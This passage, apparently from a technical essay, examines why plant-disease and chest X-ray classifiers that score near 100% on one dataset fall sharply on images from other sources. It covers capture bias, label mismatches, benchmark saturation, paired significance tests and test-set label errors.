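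Removing the backgrounds did not help the network find the disease, though. Its accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.9%, and both scores are below the 58.5% it would have got by always answering "early blight". Cutting out the leaves may have introduced new errors, but the result suggests that the network had learned little about blight that applied to these leaves. Ahmad, Gamal and Saraswat (2023), in *Toward Generalization of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Identification*, had more success with corn diseases. Their highest accuracy across collections, 81.6%, came from a network trained on field photographs with the backgrounds removed.

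Ghosh and colleagues also trained a network on field photographs and tested it on PlantVillage's clean laboratory pictures of potato leaves. It scored 44.2%, slightly below the 46.5% it would have scored by always choosing the largest class, and recognised none of the 100 leaves with late blight. Clutter and poor light therefore can't be the only obstacles, and this network too had learned something particular to its own collection. They also noticed that most of PlantVillage's early blight leaves have many small spots, while its late blight leaves have one or two large ones. A network could separate those classes by the size and number of the spots, but it would then fail on plants at a different stage of disease.

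Changing the background can't show whether a network fails because the conditions are unfamiliar or because it relied on traces of the photo session on the leaf itself. Separating these explanations would require photographing new leaves with PlantVillage's camera and sheets, in the random order that Model and Shamir recommend. A network that failed only because it had never seen clutter or shade should still score close to 99% on these pictures. To isolate the effect of clutter and shade, photographers could take a picture of each leaf first on the plant and then on the sheet.

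Differences in class definitions can lower a classifier's score even when the network makes no error. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) warns that collections label diseases differently, which makes cross-dataset tests difficult. Researchers disagree on how many classes PlantVillage and PlantDoc share. Ho-Lam and Nguyen matched all 27 PlantDoc classes to PlantVillage, whereas *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) counts 21 shared classes.

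The tomato mould classes in PlantVillage and PlantDoc may show different diseases. PlantVillage's class is leaf mould, caused by the fungus *Passalora fulva*. Sapkota and colleagues identify PlantDoc's as *Botrytis cinerea*, the cause of grey mould. If they are right, even a network that has learned PlantVillage's class perfectly can't be expected to recognise PlantDoc's. To measure the effect of such mismatches, a developer could have one group of experts label both collections by the same rules. Restricted scoring can't measure it, because it removes classes missing from the new set but keeps those that match badly.

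Some of PlantDoc's labels are also wrong. Singh and colleagues say they lacked extensive expertise in plant diseases and may have mislabelled some pictures, and they show two tomato leaves that look much the same, one with bacterial spot and the other with Septoria leaf spot. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation* reports removing duplicates that appeared under different PlantDoc classes. At least one label in such a pair is wrong, unless the leaf has both diseases. The remedy is to have plant pathologists relabel the test pictures and then rescore the classifiers' existing answers.

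Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the drop. If they were the only cause, about 70% of the labels would have to be wrong for MobileNetV2 to score 28.57%, but Sapkota and colleagues' better network agreed with 63.9% of them. Nalwanga and colleagues also scored their networks on identifying only the crop, and the macro-F1 of the network trained on PlantVillage fell from 99.4% to 23.3%. Crop labels are probably wrong less often than disease labels, because people labeling photographs are much less likely to confuse an apple leaf with a corn leaf than one tomato disease with another.

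Class frequencies are the easiest cause to check, because nobody needs to take new pictures. If the network's recall for each class stayed the same, its accuracy on the new set would be:

accuracy = sum over all classes of (share of the class in the new set × recall for the class)

If only the mix of classes changed, accuracy couldn't fall below the lowest recall of any class. On PlantVillage, MobileNetV2's macro-F1 was 99.65%, so the F1 scores of its 38 classes fell short of 100% by a total of about 13 points. Even if one class accounted for the entire shortfall, its F1 would be about 87%, which requires a recall of at least 76%. Accuracy would therefore have stayed at or above 76%, but on the photographs from elsewhere it was 28.57%.

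### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Frontal chest X-rays resemble the images in near-uniform datasets because nearly every one shows a single centred chest in a standard position. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 of these X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Geirhos and colleagues' pneumonia example comes from this study. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

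Zech and colleagues trained networks on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both, with no patient's X-rays in both the training and test data. They used the Indiana data only for testing. They measured AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
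|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' data had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of their X-rays and 0.815 in Indiana, but much of that drop reflects an inflated score on the mixture. Recognising the hospital helps there, because about 91% of all the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without came from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861. On each hospital's X-rays separately, the network did about as well as the one trained on that hospital alone. It had the highest AUC of the three networks in Indiana, but only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, so the differences between the networks are uncertain.

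Another network correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. To find out whether pneumonia networks rely on the hospital to predict disease, Zech and colleagues drew new training groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were distributed between the two. In one group, 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia. In others, the rate was about ten times higher at one hospital than at the other, with the overall rate still 5%. Networks trained on the unequal groups scored better on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana. Because only the link between hospital and disease had changed, this is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in scores from one collection to another.

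Labels may matter more in other X-ray tests. In Zech and colleagues' data, people had labelled the Indiana X-rays after reading the radiologists' reports, while two different language programs had labelled the rest. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, compared several datasets and argue that the problem comes from a shift in the labels, not the images. If they are right, a network might read an unfamiliar hospital's X-rays well and still score lower because that hospital applies the label "pneumonia" differently.

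Performance can drop even between sets of images from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set that supplied its training images and 0.67 on the other, which covered a longer period of the pandemic.

### What the drops mean for the three views

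A high score may still be useful evidence about more pictures from the same source, but the drops show that 99% on PlantVillage is not a reliable estimate of accuracy on growers' photographs.

The drops help much less in deciding whether shortcuts or narrow coverage is the better explanation. Nalwanga and colleagues' network trained on PlantDoc kept more than half of its macro-F1 when they tested it on PlantVillage, while the one trained on PlantVillage kept about an eighth when tested on PlantDoc. They take this as a sign that training on cluttered field pictures carries over better, which fits the coverage explanation. But the shortcut explanation predicts the same asymmetry, because PlantDoc's pictures come from many websites and its classes therefore probably have weaker session traces. PlantVillage's pictures are also easier, which could account for some of the difference.

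The more controlled results suggest that both views are partly right. Zech and colleagues' experiment shows that a network can learn to use the source of a picture as a shortcut, and Ghosh and colleagues' potato network changed its answers when the background was removed. Yet the poor results on segmented leaves suggest that removing the background isn't enough. None of the plant studies shows how much of the drop in accuracy each problem accounts for.

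The drop on PlantDoc is also a poor estimate of what a particular grower would see. People tend to put pictures online because they show a disease clearly, and *Crop-saving with AI* reproduces a laboratory photograph of a soybean leaf that is still in PlantDoc. Accuracy also depends on the task. Asif and colleagues' network only had to tell healthy maize from diseased maize, and it recognised 96.4% of 336 diseased leaves that probably came from PlantDoc. A grower who knows the crop and wants to know whether something is wrong with it needs a classifier to do an easier task than the one on which MobileNetV2 was 28.57% accurate.

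## Whether larger and more varied training data removes the problem

Researchers disagree about how much collecting more pictures would help a leaf classifier that scores 99% on PlantVillage but about 30% on photographs from the web. Mohanty and colleagues called training on ever larger public datasets a clear path to diagnosing crop diseases by smartphone. According to Noyan, they thought that more pictures, and more varied ones, would be enough to prevent the drop. Noyan doubts this because, if the drop comes from a bias in the way photographers made PlantVillage, more pictures of the same kind won't help, and pictures from elsewhere may introduce a new bias. He accepts that new pictures can reduce the problem if developers take great care, so the disagreement is mainly about how to add data.

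### How a new source can give away the class

Noyan's example is a 2018 study by K. P. Ferentinos, who extended PlantVillage from 38 classes to 58 and reported 99.53% accuracy. Of the 58 classes, 28 contained only laboratory pictures, 18 contained only field pictures, and 12 contained both. A network that can distinguish field pictures from laboratory pictures, which shouldn't be hard, can rule out 28 classes for every field picture and 18 for every laboratory picture without using any information from the leaf.

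To see how far this cue could take a network, imagine a program that recognises the source of a picture and nothing else. Its best strategy is to answer with the most common class in that source, so:

accuracy from the source alone = sum over all sources of (share of all pictures that come from that source and belong to its most common class)

If Ferentinos's classes were equally large, and those with both field and laboratory pictures were split evenly between the two, a program that used only the source of each picture could get at most 1/58 + 1/58, or 3.4%, of them right. That is twice the rate for guessing but far below 99.53%. In general, with K equally large classes and S sources, such a program's accuracy can't exceed S/K. It could therefore get every picture right only if there were at least as many sources as classes, as there are when each class has its own photo session.

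The difference between field and laboratory matters more when a network combines it with other cues. If a crop had just two classes, healthy leaves from the laboratory and diseased ones from the field, a network that recognised the crop could classify its leaves by the background alone. It would then classify every healthy leaf in a grower's field as diseased. Noyan inferred this risk from Ferentinos's description of how he collected the pictures. The dataset isn't public, so it's unclear whether the network had learned to use the background this way.

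### Testing on the same mixture or on a new source

The held-out images in a merged collection have the same links between class and source as the training images, so a network that relies on those links still scores high. In *Mobile-Friendly Deep Learning for Plant Disease Detection*, Kumar, Monga and colleagues (2025) merged PlantVillage with PlantDoc and with PlantWild, a larger collection of photographs taken outside the laboratory. Their best network, small enough for a phone, scored 94.7% on a held-out fifth of the merged images, which cover 101 classes from 33 crops. The network handles a wide range of diseases for its size, but its score doesn't show how it would do on pictures from a fourth source.

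Even for the mixture, 94.7% is probably too high. Kumar and colleagues enlarged the smaller classes by adding up to four altered copies of each original, for example rotated, blurred or recoloured. The size of their test set suggests that they split the pictures into training and test sets only after adding the copies. If the split was random, a test picture with four other versions had a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one of them in the training set.

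PlantVillage covers only 14 crops, so at least 19 of the 33 have no PlantVillage pictures, and Noyan's objection applies here too. The results for single classes also suggest that laboratory pictures raise the average. Of the five classes that Kumar and colleagues list as most accurate, four are in PlantVillage, including grape esca at 100% and healthy corn at 99.9%. The three they list as hardest, leaf spots of eggplant, cauliflower and cabbage, are not in PlantVillage, and the network got only 74% to 78% of them right. Kumar and colleagues attribute the low scores to subtle or similar-looking symptoms, which may be part of the reason. Separate scores for the laboratory and field pictures would help show whether the laboratory pictures raise the average.

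Using only field pictures doesn't make a test independent either. The robot that filmed tomato plants for Sapkota and colleagues took a frame every 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, so neighbouring frames may show the same damaged leaf. The team divided the frames at random and warn that this probably inflated their near-perfect scores. They recommend keeping whole filming sessions together. They could also train on their July frames and test on their August frames, although the late blight frames would still come from a separate field in both months.

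Classifiers usually score lower on images from new sources. Ahmad and colleagues' best corn network, for example, reached 81.6% on another collection. Zech and colleagues' X-ray results suggest that mixing sources may help, since the network trained on two hospital systems did best on X-rays from a third. But that network also trained on more X-rays, so its advantage may come from quantity as much as variety.

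### Models pretrained on pictures from the web

Instead of collecting varied leaf photographs, a developer can start from a model already trained on a great variety of other pictures. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, learned from captioned web pictures to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and a text that fits it. To classify a leaf, CLIP compares the picture with a short text for each class, such as the name of a disease, and picks the closest match. It can do this without any labelled leaf pictures, although a few usually help.

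*Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* compares several ways of adapting CLIP using 16 PlantVillage pictures per class. The researchers tested each method on other PlantVillage pictures and on 1,968 PlantDoc photographs. For the PlantDoc test, they adapted CLIP only to the 21 classes shared by the two collections. They averaged all results over ten random choices of training pictures.

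| Method | PlantVillage (38 classes) | PlantDoc (21 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 33.1% | 45.4% |
| KgCoOp | 57.0% | 53.6% |
| CoOp | 82.3% | 47.5% |
| PLOT++ | 85.7% | 47.8% |
| The researchers' own method | 93.2% | 57.0% |

Without adaptation, CLIP did worse on PlantVillage than on PlantDoc. The PlantVillage test has more classes, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that PlantVillage isn't especially easy for a model that hasn't trained on it. Networks that score 99% on PlantVillage may owe much of their success to regularities they learned from the collection itself.

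CoOp and KgCoOp both learn a text prompt for each class, but KgCoOp also penalises prompts whose CLIP embeddings are far from those of hand-written prompts. With the penalty, accuracy was 25 points lower on PlantVillage and 6 points higher on PlantDoc. A developer who chose by PlantVillage accuracy would have picked CoOp, the worse of the two for field use.

The researchers' method, which adds written descriptions of symptoms and adjusts a small part of CLIP, did best on both. It scored 57.0% on PlantDoc, well above the 31.35% that Ho-Lam and Nguyen's MobileNetV2 reached after training on PlantVillage, though their test had 27 classes and different pictures. Broad pretraining therefore seems to help considerably with unfamiliar conditions. The researchers found no near-duplicates between PlantVillage and PlantDoc, but that check doesn't cover CLIP's training pictures, which came from the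 web, like PlantDoc's.

Most of the remaining errors are probably confusions between diseases of the same crop. The researchers' method scored 74.6% on the 13 classes from other crops but only 40.7% on the eight tomato classes. In the version of PlantDoc that Sapkota and colleagues describe, about 26% of the pictures in those eight classes show yellow leaf curl virus. If the proportions were similar here, a classifier that always gave that answer would have scored slightly higher than CLIP without adaptation, which got 24.0%.

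Newer multimodal models can take a picture and text together and write an answer. Sapkota and colleagues gave two small ones, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, each PlantDoc picture along with the answers of two ordinary classifiers trained on PlantDoc. Accuracy was 68.5% when Gemma made the final decision, compared with 63.9% for the better classifier. The gain is about 12 pictures out of 252, so some of it may be luck. On the robot's tomato frames, the best multimodal result was within a percentage point of the best classifier's.

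The multimodal models mostly helped by choosing between the two classifiers' answers. The classifiers disagreed on 41.7% of the PlantDoc pictures, and on those Qwen was 7.6 points more accurate than the better classifier. When a multimodal model gave an answer that neither classifier had given, it was right at most 17.6% of the time. Those pictures may have been unusually hard, and larger models might do better. But for these two multimodal models, general knowledge from pretraining did not make up for the lack of training on leaf diseases.

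### Guessing which collection a picture came from

A large collection of web photographs can still have capture bias, even though the pictures come from many cameras and places. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested this by training a program to guess which of twelve collections a picture came from, using hand-designed features and 1,000 pictures from each collection. If all twelve were fair samples of the same visual world, the program could do no better than chance, which was 8%. It got 39% of new pictures right. When they used only cars cut out of pictures from five of the collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for chance. Some of the differences were easy to see, such as the many side views in Caltech 101 and the many racing cars in ImageNet.

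They also trained programs to find pictures with cars, using one collection for training and others for testing. They measured average precision, which is high when a program ranks pictures with cars above those without.

| Trained on | Tested on the same collection | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 96.9% | 26.7% |
| MSRC | 68.4% | 26.8% |
| ImageNet | 57.4% | 34.4% |
| PASCAL | 35.2% | 32.6% |
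| LabelMe | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| SUN09 | 28.2% | 19.8% |

Overall, average precision fell from 53.4% when programs were tested on the collection they were trained on to 27.5% on other collections. Harder test pictures could partly explain the drop for PlantDoc, but they can't explain this one, because every collection counts equally as a test set in both averages. The program trained on Caltech 101, whose objects are mostly centred and uncluttered, scored by far the highest on its own collection. The program trained on PASCAL scored only 35.2% on its own collection but did better than the Caltech 101 program on the others.

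Torralba and Efros then estimated how much a training picture from one collection is worth on another collection's test. They looked for the number α at which:

performance with n pictures from the test's own collection = performance with n ÷ α pictures from the other collection

For LabelMe cars on the PASCAL test, α was 0.26, so about four LabelMe cars were needed to replace one PASCAL car. PASCAL had 1,250 cars for training. Torralba and Efros estimate that a modest improvement would take ten times as many PASCAL cars, or about 50,000 LabelMe cars. Caltech 101 cars did not help at all on PASCAL. The methods are now old, but these results show why the number of added pictures is a poor predictor of how much they will help.

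### What a network recognises in a web collection

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the guessing game with modern networks and three much larger collections: YFCC (100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned pictures from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned pictures from an archive of web pages). A network trained on a million pictures from each identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, where random guessing would get 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

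Memorising the training pictures can't explain the network's accuracy, because the test pictures were new. Liu and He confirmed this by drawing three sets at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorise which set each training picture belonged to if there weren't too many pictures, but it was right about new ones only a third of the time. With the real collections, accuracy rose when the network was given more training pictures, and also when the pictures were randomly altered during training, which makes them harder to memorise. What the network learned also helped somewhat with recognising objects. A simple classifier built on the trained network got 27.7% of ImageNet's pictures right, compared with 6.7% for one built on an untrained network.

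That doesn't show whether the network had learned the subjects of the pictures or technical traces such as compression. To suppress these traces, Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise or changed the colours, and retrained the network each time. It still scored 75% to 81%, so they concluded that it was using more than low-level traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these changes did not remove an important trace, the picture's original size. Developers usually resize all pictures to one size before training, which leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size. The three collections contain different mixtures of sizes, so these patterns could reveal which collection a picture came from.

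Three networks trained on the same game reached accuracies of 84% to 87% and were then shown artificial textures without any objects. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned 75% to 83% to DataComp, where that size is most common. They assigned 49% to 57% of the 640 by 640 textures to CC, which has the most pictures of that size. This shift suggests that the networks used image size to identify the dataset.

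Their other experiments are harder to interpret. Shrinking every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarging it again lowered accuracy to between 68% and 72%, but this step also removes detail. In another test, they kept only the difference between each picture and a copy they had shrunk and enlarged again. Networks trained on these differences scored 88% to 89%, higher than networks trained on the original pictures. The differences contain the marks of resizing, but they also contain edges and fine texture from the pictures' content.

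To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou did not train on the names of the collections. They used DINOv2, a network trained to give similar outputs for different crops and colourings of the same picture. A program sorted the outputs into three groups, which they then matched to the three collections so that as many pictures as possible were correctly placed. This put 47% of the pictures in the right group, compared with 33% by chance. The same procedure recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 82% accuracy, so it can find groups when the content differs clearly. They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the 84.7% suggests.

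The texture experiment is good evidence that networks use picture size, but the sorting experiment may understate differences in content. Torralba and Efros noticed that a web search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. If most mugs in one collection had the handle on the right and most in another had it on the left, a trained network could learn the difference, while a sorting program would probably put all the mugs together.

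Merging collections is risky because differences between them can let a network recognise a picture's source. PlantVillage's pictures measure 256 by 256 pixels, while photographs from the web come in many sizes. Resizing might leave differences that let a network recognise the PlantVillage pictures even if the developer had removed every background. The developer could check by training a network to identify the source from the leaves alone.

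### Keeping class and source independent

Greater variety does seem to help with unfamiliar conditions. In another experiment, Liu and He trained one network without labels on each of six web collections, and another on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of pictures. The network trained on the mixture had the lowest average loss across the six collections (lower is better), at 1.871, compared with 1.912 for the best network trained on a single collection. Since quantity was fixed, variety must account for the difference. But on each collection, the network trained only on that collection did better than the one trained on the mixture. All six test collections had contributed to the mixture, so the experiment doesn't show how the network trained on it would do on a seventh.

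Variety removes capture bias only if it also breaks the link between class and source. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pictures of each of two diseases. The formula for accuracy from the source alone then gives:

| Disease A | Disease B | Accuracy from the source alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 laboratory | 1,000 field | 100% |
| 900 laboratory, 100 field | 100 laboratory, 900 field | 90% |
| 500 laboratory, 500 field | 500 laboratory, 500 field | 50% |
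| 900 laboratory, 100 field | 900 laboratory, 100 field | 50% |

The first three collections are equally varied, with 1,000 pictures from each setting, but the source helps predict the class in the first two and not in the third. It doesn't help in the last collection either, even though field pictures are scarce there. Sources can differ in size as long as each contains the classes in the same proportions. These proportions matter in practice. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, unequal pneumonia rates at two hospitals improved the networks' scores at those hospitals but not at a third.

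Balancing laboratory and field pictures isn't enough if each disease was still photographed in its own laboratory session. A network could then classify the laboratory pictures by the light or the sheet, and the rest by the symptoms. This would inflate its score on the laboratory pictures, though it would still have to learn the symptoms to classify the field pictures. If each disease in the field pictures came from a different farm, the network might not learn the symptoms from those pictures either.

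Noyan recommends that before collecting any pictures, developers list the conditions that could affect the images, then hold each condition constant or randomise it. For a leaf collection, that would mean photographing every disease on every farm, with the same phones and in random order. Not every disease occurs on every farm, so developers may have to settle for photographing each disease on many farms.

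## How much scores near 100% can tell us

A developer who changes a leaf classifier or its training data usually compares the new version with the old one on the same test set. On PlantVillage, the results of such comparisons often differ by only a few pictures. Li and colleagues' classifier beat its closest rival by 0.01 percentage points on 8,145 test pictures, or about one picture.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close together but not near that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model may still pull ahead. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were saturated, and older ones were more often so. If a benchmark is a valid measure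 of its task, saturation means that models have mastered the task. That is hard to believe of classifiers trained on PlantVillage, because they do so badly on photographs from outside the dataset.

### Pictures that can separate two classifiers

Two classifiers' scores on the same test can differ only because of pictures that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the classifiers make n₁ and n₂ errors, there are at most n₁ + n₂ such pictures, so when both scores are near 100%, these pictures are only a small share of the test.

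Ho-Lam and Nguyen tested their networks on 8,146 PlantVillage pictures. MobileNetV2 scored 99.77%, which is 19 errors, and ResNet18 scored 99.67%, which is 27. At most 46 pictures, or 0.6% of the test set, can therefore help show which network is better.

ImageNet has many more informative pictures, though fewer than its size suggests. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 very different networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. At least 10 of the networks got the same 46.0% of the pictures right, and at least 10 got another 11.5% wrong, so most of the differences between the networks had to come from the remaining 42.5%. When Meding and colleagues left out the very easy and very hard pictures, networks that had seemed to make similar errors differed a lot, and some pairs made almost independent errors.

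### The paired test

People usually compare two scores by putting a 95% margin of error around each. Yadav and Bottou show that this can hide a real difference. In their example, one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 pictures and another makes 170. The error rates are 2.0% and 1.7%, each with a margin of about 0.3 points, so the intervals overlap.

But both classifiers saw the same pictures, and a test can use that fact. Suppose that 40 pictures fool only the first classifier and 10 fool only the second. If the two were equally good, each of these 50 pictures would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. The lead after d fair tosses has a standard deviation of √d, so a lead this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if:

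lead in correct answers ≥ 1.7 × √(number of pictures that only one classifier gets right)

The lead here is 40 − 10 = 30, which is above the threshold of 1.7 × √50, or about 12, so the second classifier is clearly better.

The conclusion also holds when researchers make many comparisons. With enough comparisons, some classifiers will appear better by luck, so a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of comparisons. Yadav and Bottou calculate that the second classifier's lead would still be statistically significant if it were one of 4,545 comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the corrected margin of uncertainty around the first classifier's error rate is half a percentage point. Strictly, the correction requires researchers to choose all the comparisons before seeing any results, which people who use a public benchmark rarely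 do.

Yadav and Bottou add that four extra errors in 10,000 can be enough to show that one classifier is worse. This holds only if the better classifier makes no errors that the other avoids. Even then, the formula slightly overstates the evidence for such small numbers, because if the two classifiers were equally accurate, all four errors would still fall on that particular classifier one time in 16, or about 6% of the time.

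### Nineteen errors against 27

On PlantVillage, the margins for MobileNetV2 and ResNet18 are 0.11 and 0.13 points, so their intervals overlap. The paired test might still separate them, but Ho-Lam and Nguyen report the networks' accuracies and not how many errors they share. MobileNetV2's lead is eight pictures whatever the overlap, while the lead it needs depends on the overlap:

| Both wrong | Only MobileNetV2 wrong | Only ResNet18 wrong | Lead needed |
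|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 14 | 5 | 13 | 7.2 |
| 12 | 7 | 15 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 10 | 18 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 19 | 27 | 11.5 |

The lead is convincing by the formula if the networks share at least 12 errors, but an exact calculation based on coin tosses raises the minimum to 14.

MobileNetV2 and ResNet18 may well share that many errors. Meding and colleagues measured how much networks' errors overlap, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. Variants of one network scored about 0.7 on ImageNet, even when they differed in architecture. At 0.7, MobileNetV2 and ResNet18 would share about 16 errors, enough for the lead to be meaningful. But the networks in that experiment got about 31% of ImageNet wrong, and the few errors on PlantVillage may not overlap in the same way. Anyone with both lists of errors could check this quickly.

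The paired test would show only that this particular MobileNetV2 is better than this particular ResNet18 on PlantVillage pictures. Ho-Lam and Nguyen trained each network only once, and training with another random seed could easily change eight answers. They would have to train each design several times to show that one is better than the other.

Ho-Lam and Nguyen also tried distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one's probabilities as well as from the labels. TinyCNN scored 98.88% (91 errors) with ordinary training and 98.81% (97 errors) with distillation from MobileNetV2. For the six-error difference to be meaningful, the two versions would have to share at least 88 errors. Ho-Lam and Nguyen reasonably conclude that distillation brought no measurable improvement on a benchmark this close to saturation. It might still help on harder pictures, where the larger network's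 probabilities would carry more information than the labels alone.

PlantVillage can still separate MobileNetV2 from TinyCNN. The lead is 72 pictures, and a lead of only about 18 would be enough even if the networks shared no errors.

Whether this makes PlantVillage saturated depends on how we measure it. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, R, and define:

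saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of test items with its square root. Ho-Lam and Nguyen have only four main results, but the formula can be applied to the best and worst of them. Counting their 8,146 pictures as about 90 gives an index of 0.55, which Akhtar and colleagues would call moderate saturation. With the full 8,146, the index is practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues found similar sensitivity in their own data, where using the full sizes kept the benchmarks in much the same order but left only 18.3% in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether two classifiers differ.

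### A gap of 0.9 points that became 15

A classifier with a small lead on PlantVillage can have a large lead on other images. MobileNetV2 was 0.9 points ahead of TinyCNN on PlantVillage and 15.5 points ahead on Ho-Lam and Nguyen's 252 PlantDoc photographs. TinyCNN was only 1.1 points short of 100% on PlantVillage, so no classifier could have beaten it by more than that. Other ways of measuring the gap account for this limit.

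One way to compare two networks that score near 100% is to take the ratio of their errors. Another is to take the difference in their log-odds. The log-odds (or logit) of an accuracy p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). On this scale, going from 50% to 90% is the same step as going from 90% to about 98.8%.

| | PlantVillage | PlantDoc |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, accuracy | 99.77% | 28.57% |
| TinyCNN, accuracy | 98.88% | 13.10% |
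| Gap in percentage points | 0.9 | 15.5 |
| TinyCNN's error rate ÷ MobileNetV2's | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.58 | 0.98 |

The gap in percentage points is about 17 times as wide on PlantDoc as on PlantVillage. The gap is much narrower on PlantDoc when measured by the error ratio, and somewhat narrower in log-odds, although the difference between 1.58 and 0.98 is within the margin of error. So PlantVillage did show clearly that TinyCNN was worse, but the gap in points there could not be used to estimate how many more correct answers a user would get from MobileNetV2 on unfamiliar photographs.

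Some of the gap may also come from ImageNet pretraining, which TinyCNN lacked. A pretrained TinyCNN would show how much.

### Wrong labels near the ceiling

When a classifier makes only 19 errors, even a few wrong labels matter. If a share e of the labels is wrong, a classifier that always gives the true answer scores 1 − e, and any classifier that scores higher must reproduce some of the wrong labels.

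Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten well-known test sets. A program flagged pictures whose labels disagreed with a trained network's confident answers, and five paid online workers judged each one. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it.

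| Test set | Pictures | Confirmed label errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 54 | 0.54% |
| Caltech 256 | 29,780 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 50,000 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

MNIST's labels are very good, but its best classifiers are now close to the limit of what test scores can show. *Pruning Distorted Images in MNIST Handwritten Digits* (Amarnath and Vinay Kumar, 2023) lists 22 published methods with error rates between 0.21% and 0.45%, or 21 to 45 errors each. Up to 15 of each method's errors could come from wrong or disputed labels. The confidence interval for the best method's error rate, 0.12% to 0.30%, overlaps with the intervals of all but one of the others.

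If PlantVillage had MNIST's rate of wrong labels, about 12 of Ho-Lam and Nguyen's test labels would be wrong. At CIFAR-10's rate, 44 would be wrong, which is more than MobileNetV2's total number of errors. The test set could still have that many wrong labels, because PlantVillage often contains several pictures of the same leaf. If an expert misdiagnosed a leaf, all its pictures presumably have the same wrong label, and a network that learned that label from the training pictures would be marked correct for repeating it in the test.

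Northcutt and colleagues' figures are probably too low, because workers saw only the flagged pictures. When experts checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which would bring the total for ImageNet to about 20%. Many of these labels are incomplete rather than plainly wrong. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found that more than a fifth of 10,000 ImageNet pictures contain objects from at least two classes. Networks scored about 10 points lower on these pictures, but the gap almost vanished when the name of any object in the picture counted as correct. They also found that people without special training could hardly tell the best networks' answers from the official labels, so such people can no longer judge which network is better.

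Single-object images on plain backgrounds largely avoid the problem of having several valid labels. But a leaf can still have two diseases, and an expert can still mistake one disease for another.

Correcting the labels rarely changes which classifier comes first. When Northcutt and colleagues removed the errors they had found in ImageNet, the order of 34 networks stayed much the same. But the order nearly reversed when they tested only on the mislabelled pictures for which workers agreed on a better label. NASNet, which ranked first by the original labels, came 29th by the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 went from last to first. This is partly because an answer that matches the original label on these pictures can't also match the corrected one, but it also means that the stronger networks had learned to predict the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would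 overtake the larger ResNet-50 on correct labels if such pictures made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

### New pictures from the same source

Thousands of researchers have chosen classifier designs by their scores on the same public test sets. Some of those designs may have scored best because they happened to suit the test pictures, in which case their scores would overstate their accuracy even on new pictures from the same source.

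Yadav and Bottou checked this for MNIST by reconstructing the 50,000 digits that its makers had left out of the released test set. They then tested old and modern methods on these lost digits.

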